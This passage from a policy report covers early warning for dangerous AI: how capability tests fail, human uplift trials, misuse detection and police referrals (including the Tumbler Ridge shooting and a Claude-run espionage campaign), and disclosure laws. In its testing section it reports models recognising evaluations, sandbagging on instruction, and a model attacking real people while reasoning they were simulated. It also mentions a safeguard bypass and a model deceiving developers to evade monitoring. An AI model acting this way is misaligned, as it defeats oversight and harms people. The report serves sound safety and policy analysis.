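The results are much worse if testing thins out just above the threshold. With r falling to 0.1 after level 6, the sparse tests miss the crossing 40% of the time and the better ones about 10%. If the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested part of the scale, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. A developer that tests only for the most severe dangers badly underestimates its models until they reach that level.

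The same formula gives the chance that an alert will go off in time. If the alert is at level 3 and the danger at level 5, the better tests have a 1 − e^(−2 × 2) ≈ 98% chance of setting off the alert by the time the danger arrives. With the same margin, the sparse tests have only a 63% chance, because fewer of them fall inside it.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Their numbers are illustrative and real dangers don't lie on one scale, but Gemini 3 Pro's results show the kind of gap they describe. The model solved nearly all of an older set of challenges and none of a newer set. Bova and colleagues also warn that staff working to a deadline may dismiss an early alert as a false positive and add tests to justify the dismissal. A developer can guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence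 would justify moving an alert threshold.

### How tests fail, and how to notice

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and prompts, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. From 5% to 71%, the odds of success rise more than fortyfold, which is far too large an increase for a fourfold margin to cover. The usual sign of weak elicitation is that a second team gets a much higher score from the same model. If outside teams typically double a model's measured ability, the developer should double its margin too, from a factor of four to a factor of eight.

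Saturated tests are easier to spot, because successive models all score near the top. Google retired several older cyber tests because they added little to its main one. Mowshowitz summed up Mythos Preview's cyber results as "yes" in *Claude Mythos* (April 2026). A developer has to build a harder test while the old one still distinguishes successive models, or it will have no measurements just as ability approaches the danger level.

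A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does. Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

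Both figures come from tests of behaviour. The main worry in a capability test is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models could do this on human instructions or by their own choice. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026) reports that by December 2025 AISI had found models that could sandbag when told to, but none that did so spontaneously. Sandbagging casts doubt only on low scores, because a model that produces a working attack has shown that it is capable of producing one.

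Developers can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores on realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, or by training a copy of the model to do the task and checking whether the copy scores much higher. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this training requires examples, which nobody has for attacks that humans haven't yet invented.

A model's belief that it is being tested is also a weak reason to discount its bad behaviour. During a British government evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions of the test, it frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.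 They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

A sudden jump in ability from one model to the next can use up the margin. Anthropic's models had followed a clear trend on its capability index until Mythos Preview came out well above it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes this largely to Anthropic having learned to train a bigger model usefully. He also reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, in which Mythos Preview merely moved Anthropic from behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. For Anthropic's own alert thresholds, the comparison with its earlier models matters more. If a new model has twice the ability the trend predicts, a fourfold margin shrinks to twofold and lasts three months instead of six. Testing partly trained versions of an unusually large model would reveal some of the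 jump earlier.

### Trials with people

A model may answer every question about a pathogen correctly and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. To measure how much a model helps, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare the results.

OpenAI published one of the first such trials in January 2024, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Participants answered written questions about the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but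 a trial with about 25 people on each side has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. GPT-4 is also now several generations old, and written answers are weak evidence of laboratory skill.

Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences, including the one on the core tasks, was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,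 with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is much better evidence than written answers, and it suggests that high scores on biology tests had overstated how much help novices would get in the lab. It doesn't rule out a meaningful effect, because so few people finished that even ten completions against five would not have been statistically significant. It also provides no evidence about experts or later models.

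Such trials are also slow. About six months passed between the end of the laboratory work and publication. If ability doubles every three months, the margin needs a factor of four to cover that delay alone. Trials with people are therefore better for checking whether a quick test predicts real danger than for giving early warning.

### What to do when the result is unclear

Many test results fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. A developer can act when it cannot rule out the danger, or wait until someone has shown that the danger is real. METR's template and Google's framework both take the first, more cautious approach. Google describes such a model as one it "cannot rule out being at" the critical level.

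Whether to add a safeguard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a safeguard does 1 unit of harm whether or not it is needed, and a real danger does 50 units without it. If the safeguard works perfectly, it is worth having whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/50, or 2%. If it prevents only half the harm, the threshold is 4%. Researchers usually call an effect significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial can easily fail that test and still leave far more than a 4% chance of danger.

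Anthropic took precautions when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, though it had not established this. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people using only the internet. Anthropic added filters for a narrow range of weapons questions and tightened the security of the model's weights. The laboratory results from Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained less from models of that period than Anthropic feared. The decision was still reasonable, because those results did not yet exist and Anthropic could loosen the filters later.

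Precaution becomes more burdensome as more models fall into the uncertain range and safeguards cover more subjects. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), Mowshowitz estimated that Fable 5's safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI development interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. He thought this was worth accepting because the practical alternative was no public access to a model that strong.

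In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Its evidence included an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5, a model about two months older. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model.

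Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. That is a serious weakness for early warning. The estimate of time saved rose by almost 80% between the two models, and without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell how many more such increases Anthropic would accept. They also cannot tell whether the company had ruled out the danger or merely found that nobody had yet demonstrated it.

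## Detecting misuse and deciding whom to report

Capability tests reveal little about who will use a model or why. To learn that, a developer has to look at its usage records. If it searches them for people planning harm, it is trying to produce a warning of intent. Almost everyone in the records is harmless, so most of the work is ruling people out.

### What a developer can see

When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can normally read their requests and the model's answers. It also has account details, any payment records, and the times and volume of use. Together these may show that several accounts belong to one person or group. Payment data can help identify a user but not the user's purpose, and requests are better evidence of what someone is curious about than of what they will do.

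Users sometimes ask explicitly for help with misuse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from those reports that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

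OpenAI screens conversations in stages, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It first uses automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply against structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

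This monitoring covers only what passes through the developer's own systems, so it misses anyone running an openly released model elsewhere. If a customer resells access, the developer may see one account and not know who is using it. If an organisation runs the model on systems it controls, known as a private deployment, the contract may prevent the developer from seeing the conversations. A month without alarms is therefore evidence about one company's service, but only weak evidence about what hostile groups are doing.

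### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a large spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained.

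Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also slowed the group down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data, such as login details that did not work.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It also told industry partners. The public learned of the operation on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

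The report does not specify when the campaign began, which authorities Anthropic told or on what day each target was warned, so outsiders cannot work out how much lead time anyone had. The warning came too late to prevent break-ins at organisations the group had already entered, though it may have limited the damage. Some of the other targets may have heard in time to prevent a break-in.

The case was a warning of capability as well as intent. Anthropic's tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but Anthropic wrote in its public summary that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used them at scale. The published report was less useful to other defenders because it contains no list of network addresses or file signatures to search for in their logs, although Anthropic may have shared one privately. It also gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

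Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its misuse report of September 2026 covered dozens of labelled groups, according to an index of Anthropic's publications.

GTG-1002 was already attacking people when Anthropic noticed it, so there was little doubt about its intent. It is much harder to judge the intent of someone who has so far only talked about violence.

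### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a staff member at the secondary school, before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

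The decision was close. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous Wall Street Journal sources cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones later reported that she had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If that is right, OpenAI had information about a specific target, though not the place she eventually attacked.

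Who made the final decision not to alert the police is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the department that handles public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that department was involved or that public relations played any part. Chief executive Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

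The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), she used a second account to discuss firearms and mass shootings between June 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but OpenAI found this account only after her name became public. OpenAI had banned her without a referral, which in effect closed the case while she went on planning.

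Castanet reported that police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. OpenAI could not see those visits in its own records, and the police did not know about the account. Nobody can say whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting, but it would have let someone consider the visits and the account together.

### What OpenAI and governments changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible. It no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before referring an account. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it had banned in June. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

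O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If they were in force before the shooting, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had recently banned. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reported that the Canadian government asked for a review of earlier cases only after the shooting. OpenAI has since undertaken one and is in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, according to the AI minister's office. Developers should recheck old cases whenever they loosen their criteria.

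OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months after that, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. To judge the referrals, readers would need to know how many cases reviewers examined and what the police found.

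The law has changed less. Canadian privacy law allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, as Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots. It would require operators to describe any protocols they have for alerting the police to serious risks and to disclose how often they do so, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). A new commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police.

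British Columbia's attorney general objected that the bill lacked a requirement the province had asked for, that companies report violent content (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The province has also sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. According to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company.

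### Why most alarms are false

It may seem that a company should simply report everyone its systems flag. Suppose a service has one billion users, of whom 100 are seriously plotting an attack. An automated screen catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else:

true alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is a plotter, even though the screen is very good. It flags 90% of plotters and 0.01% of everyone else, so a plotter is 9,000 times as likely to be flagged. But the odds that a random user is a plotter are only about 1 to 10 million. Multiplying them by 9,000 gives 9 to 10,000, or about 1 to 1,100.

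The number of plotters is a guess. The Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls in England in 2024, reviewed more than 30 cases worldwide in which AI had assisted attackers, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. That count leaves out plots that nobody discovered or that came to nothing. Even with 1,000 plotters, the screen would raise 900 true alarms, less than 1% of all alarms.

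A large company could afford to have people read all these conversations. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 alarms would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 13 reviewers. If the police spent ten hours on each, they would need a million hours, or about 500 officers working full-time for a year. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reported that YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry the authorities would be "inundated" if the company referred all the hate speech it removed. YouTube has its own reasons to resist a duty to report, but the estimate above supports its claim.

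Bulk reporting is more practical when the content itself is the offence, because a system can match known illegal images against a database. No comparable database exists for identifying a user's intentions. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

### What a referral should require

Reviewers need signs that are much more common in real plotters' conversations than in false alarms, such as a specific target, access to the means of attack and a date in the near future. Suppose each of these three signs appears in 60% of the plotters' conversations and 5% of the false alarms, independently of the others. The table applies three possible rules to the 90 true and 100,000 false alarms.

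| Refer to the police if the conversation has | Plotters referred | Innocent people referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 84 | about 14,300 | 0.6% |
| Any two signs | 58 | about 725 | 7% |
| All three signs | 19 | about 12 | 61% |

The percentages are invented, and in real conversations the signs would often occur together. Still, the table illustrates the tradeoff in a change like OpenAI's. A company that requires all three signs rarely reports an innocent person, but it fails to report almost four-fifths of the plotters its screen has flagged. Requiring only two signs finds three times as many plotters, but 12 or 13 innocent people are reported for each one.

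Companies should weigh the three signs (a target, the means and a date) differently. A target and the means make it more likely that a plot is real, whereas a date mainly determines how quickly the police have to act. Dates are also the least reliable part of a warning, as Grabo found with military attacks. A company that refers only imminent threats discards the warnings with the longest lead time, which was eight months at Tumbler Ridge.

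A better rule would be to refer any case with two signs and to choose where to send it based on the date. If someone has a target and the means but has given no date, the developer can send the case to a specialist police unit that has days or weeks to make enquiries. A date within the next few days justifies an emergency call even if one of the other signs is missing, because there is no time to wait for more evidence. The developer would keep cases with a single sign, and its reviewers should leave them open after a ban. Whether this rule would have caught the Tumbler Ridge account in June depends on what the user had written about weapons by then, which OpenAI has not made public.

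Some cases meet any reasonable standard for reporting. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted places she often visited and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the local investigators who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns. Police can check a user's claim to have bought guns, which a reviewer who sees only the conversation can't do.

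### Privacy and harm to people wrongly reported

Under the two-sign rule, about 725 innocent people would come to the attention of the police. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had ensnared parents who photographed their children in the bath, and that innocent people had struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but a successful appeal can only restore an account, not undo a police visit.

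It can also be unclear what counts as a threat. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary faces a criminal charge over an entry that a human reviewer at Anthropic judged a credible threat. The state law covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them, and a court may have to decide whether that includes a diary entry typed into a chatbot.

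Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues against a low mandatory standard for reporting. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares it to requiring Google to monitor emails and report on them, which few people would accept. Heavy reporting could also make people less safe. If users expect the police to read what they write, some people in distress will stop confiding in the chatbot, and the developer will lose the warning sign and the chance to direct them to help.

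These are strong reasons to limit referrals, but the harm from a mistaken one depends largely on how the police respond. Suppose a discreet check on a harmless person does 1 unit of harm, an armed raid does 10, and either would prevent 50 units if the plot were real. The check is worthwhile if the odds of a real plot are better than 1 to 50 (about 2%), and the raid if they are better than 10 to 50 (about 17%). Under the two-sign rule, 7% of referrals involve a real plot, which would justify the check but not the raid. A developer should therefore tell the police how confident it is and why, send only the relevant parts of the conversation, and ask them to delete the information once they have cleared the person.

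### What governments know that developers do not

Police forces and intelligence agencies may know what a suspect has bought, where they have travelled, whom they have met and what they have done before. This can settle a case that looks ambiguous from the conversation alone. In the example above, a flagged user has odds of 9 to 10,000 of being a plotter. If police records contain something 100 times more common among plotters than among the other flagged users, the odds rise to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%, which is slightly better than the two-sign rule achieves.

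Giving the police all 100,000 names to find the matches would be a bad idea, because most of these people have done nothing wrong and police records reflect whom officers have dealt with in the past. Someone whose family once called for help in a mental health crisis would look more suspicious than a neighbour who wrote the same words. Comparing records only for the few hundred cases that remain after human review would be fairer.

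Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that cyberattacks are common, so companies have many examples to learn from and established ways of sharing them. Biological attacks are rare, so a developer building a classifier to recognise someone planning one has few real cases to work from. Governments also keep secret much of what they know about how hostile groups seek biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

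In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center. It would be a permanent body, set up in partnership with the leading AI companies, with a two-way classified channel. The government would share intelligence that helps companies design safeguards, classifiers and tests. The companies would promptly report suspicious behaviour in a consistent form, with sensitive details removed. Analysts would then look for patterns that no single company could see.

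The proposal followed a clash between the US government and Anthropic. On 12 June the government forced the company to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a way to bypass their safeguards that the company considered narrow, and access returned only on 30 June. Hersman blames the clash on the two sides having no shared set of facts and no routine for working together. Existing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, can share unclassified information, but in her view they lack the legal authority, secure computer systems and security-cleared staff to handle classified information. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies, but it concentrated on cyber threats, and Hersman wanted the new centre to put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first.

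Hersman makes a good case that the gap exists, but the centre would do little about attackers like the one at Tumbler Ridge, who belonged to no known group and lived in another country. Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to correct, since a company could not tell a user or an outside auditor that it had closed an account because of classified intelligence. Hersman calls for strong protection of civil liberties, which would depend largely on what companies have to hand over. An agency that knows a group is buying certain laboratory equipment could tell developers what pattern to look for. The developers could then search their own records and report only matching accounts, without giving the government everyone else's conversations.

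## Getting the warning to those who can act

It is harder for a developer to warn the right people about a dangerous capability than about a dangerous user. It can report a dangerous user to the police, who have long experience of such tip-offs. But if a new model can break into the control systems of water plants, the people who need to know include the makers of those systems, the plants' operators and the agencies that supervise them. The developer may have no contacts at any of them.

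### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities, then designed a procedure for getting warnings to those who can act (*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, 2024). They call a capability dual-use if it poses a serious risk to security or public safety, and note that many such capabilities also help defenders.

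Their procedure is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established cybersecurity practice in which someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits for a patch before publishing. The comparison is loose, because a software flaw can usually be fixed by one maker, while an AI model that is good at finding flaws threatens thousands of products at once. Restricting that model also has no effect on similar models from other companies.

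The procedure has three roles. The finder is whoever first discovers the capability, usually the developer's staff but sometimes an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a coordinator, an office that sorts reports by subject and urgency and forwards the serious ones to defenders. Defenders are organisations that can act on the reports, such as government agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers and firms that synthesise DNA. The process is private, to give defenders as much time as possible before the news gets out.

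O'Brien and colleagues want a single coordinator so that people who discover a dangerous capability know where to report it. They would divide the defensive work among groups, each led by an agency with expertise in the danger, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks. They estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Even at the upper end, each employee would handle little more than one report a week, and the budget would be small relative to the harm the coordinator might prevent.

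They found no obvious agency to house the office. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was not a regulator, so companies might talk to it more freely. CISA already exchanged threat information with private defenders. For a warning about software flaws, CISA's contacts would probably save more time than the institute's expertise in AI, because the developer can supply that expertise itself.

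### Four gaps

In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps that would stop a warning from getting through:

- **Evaluation.** Tests were unreliable, often didn't transfer from one company's model to another's, and rested on no agreed definition of a dangerous capability.
- **Reporting.** Finders had reasons to stay silent. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and many employees and contractors had signed confidentiality agreements. Checking a result could even be a crime, for example if a researcher had to make an illegal drug to prove that a model's recipe worked.
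- **Coordination.** Developers had to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an export-control agency, under a 2023 executive order. The bureau lacked the staff and the mandate to pass them on.
- **Defence.** Nobody clearly owned some of the dangers. Health agencies could take on biological risks, but no agency had responsibility for a model that deceives its developer or copies itself.

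The proposal left the first gap for others to address, and there has been some progress, including the Center's pre-release tests. The third gap widened in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, ending its reporting requirement.

### What to put in a report

O'Brien and colleagues would have a report contain:

- the developer's name and address, and the evaluator's if that is someone else
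- an identifier for the model
- a label showing how sensitive the information is
- every dangerous capability test run during training and before release, with the results and the size of the effort
- current and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident
- the computing power used for training, the number and type of chips, and their location

The computing figures help the coordinator estimate who else could soon build a similar model. The report would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a spy could use to copy it. The coordinator would also remove some details before forwarding the report.

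This list suits a coordinator better than a defender. A software maintainer can do little with a full set of test scores, and the list has no entry for when attackers might have the same ability. A developer could therefore attach a separate page for the coordinator to forward:

> Remote-access software from two named makers is affected. The model took control of a test machine in 12 of 20 attempts, without human help. Attackers may be able to do the same in four to nine months. The makers' updates, due in three weeks, would help. Until then, it would help to disconnect machines that do not need remote access. Only the makers and their security contractors may see this warning until the updates are out.

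Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information.

### How the procedure would work in a cyber case

The proposal describes a hypothetical case in which a leading company finds, partway through a training run, that its model has become far better at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the coordinator, which informs CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find and patch flaws in infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, with minimal effect.

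The outcome depends heavily on that one-year lead. If the warning takes four weeks to reach the maintainers and patching takes another twelve, the response finishes 36 weeks before a rival catches up. If the rival is only ten weeks behind, the same response finishes six weeks late. The procedure also works only if attackers either don't know of the capability or can't get a model that has it, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, so theft of the model at the start would undo the plan.

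In another example, academic researchers find a dangerous capability in a tool for designing viruses. They first tell the developer, which must report it to the coordinator if the law requires it. If the developer fails to do so, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves. Outside researchers need this second route because the developer may have commercial reasons to play down the finding.

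### The channels in December 2026

Three US states have passed laws that require some reporting, with nearly identical definitions, but for now only California's requirements apply. California's law came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a law in 2026, based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to MeriTalk, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates its core duties, including incident reports, from 1 January 2028.

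Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it with the laws in California and New York.

The remaining two channels are voluntary. One is the set of testing agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The other is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

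| Channel | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police and safety agencies in the 24-hour cases | Covered, with risk summaries every three months from large developers |
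| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or police and safety agencies | Covered in the same way, and large developers must register |
| Illinois | The same | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | The state emergency agency and attorney general, or police and safety agencies | Covered in the same way |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, or putting a model on the market | 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Incidents covered, but detailed model reports depend on a market launch |
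| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Five developers by May 2026 | The developer offers a model for testing | Set by agreement | The Center | Only if the developer offers them |
| Joint Commitment | Six companies | Findings from internal checks and outside audits | None | A committee of the company's own board | Covered, but reports stay inside the company |

The Joint Commitment does the least to get a warning out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it calls for controls on each model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. These could help a company learn more about its own models, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes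 the move towards self-regulation but concedes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

The state laws set up something like a coordinator but don't give anyone the role of defender. California may, but need not, forward incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Its law makes no provision for sending them to a software maker or a hospital. California's list of documents that may be forwarded does not include the summaries about internal models, whereas New York's office may pass those summaries to other government bodies.

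New York also requires large developers to name three contacts for official enquiries, which would save time in an emergency. The state's fines are unlikely to worry them, since the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning money at a rate of around $65 billion a year, or $1 million every eight minutes.

The laws may also miss some of the most capable models. All three apply only above 10²⁶ training operations, and McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used fewer. The laws also count computing used for any earlier model that a developer modified, so they might still cover some of these models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. California encourages but does not require incident reports for models below its threshold, and its technology department has until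 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should update its definitions.

### Incidents and capabilities

All three state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
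3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth definition can apply before anyone comes to harm. If thieves copied a frontier model and hurt nobody, the theft would not meet the first definition, although defenders would need to know within hours. California's legislature chose this deliberately. One amendment to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

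A test result is not an incident under any of the four. If a developer discovers that its model can break into hospital networks, these laws do not require it to report the finding at that point. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model. Before then, a large developer's quarterly summary on internal use might mention the result if the company thinks it relevant.

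Suppose the developer makes this discovery on 1 March, attackers get a comparable model on 1 June, and the first serious attack follows on 1 July. The table shows when a report would arrive under California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline, if both applied to capabilities as well as incidents.

| Subject of the report | With 72 hours | With 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| The capability, found on 1 March | 4 March, 89 days before attackers have it | 16 March, 77 days before |
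| The attack, on 1 July | 4 July, 33 days after attackers have it | 16 July, 45 days after |

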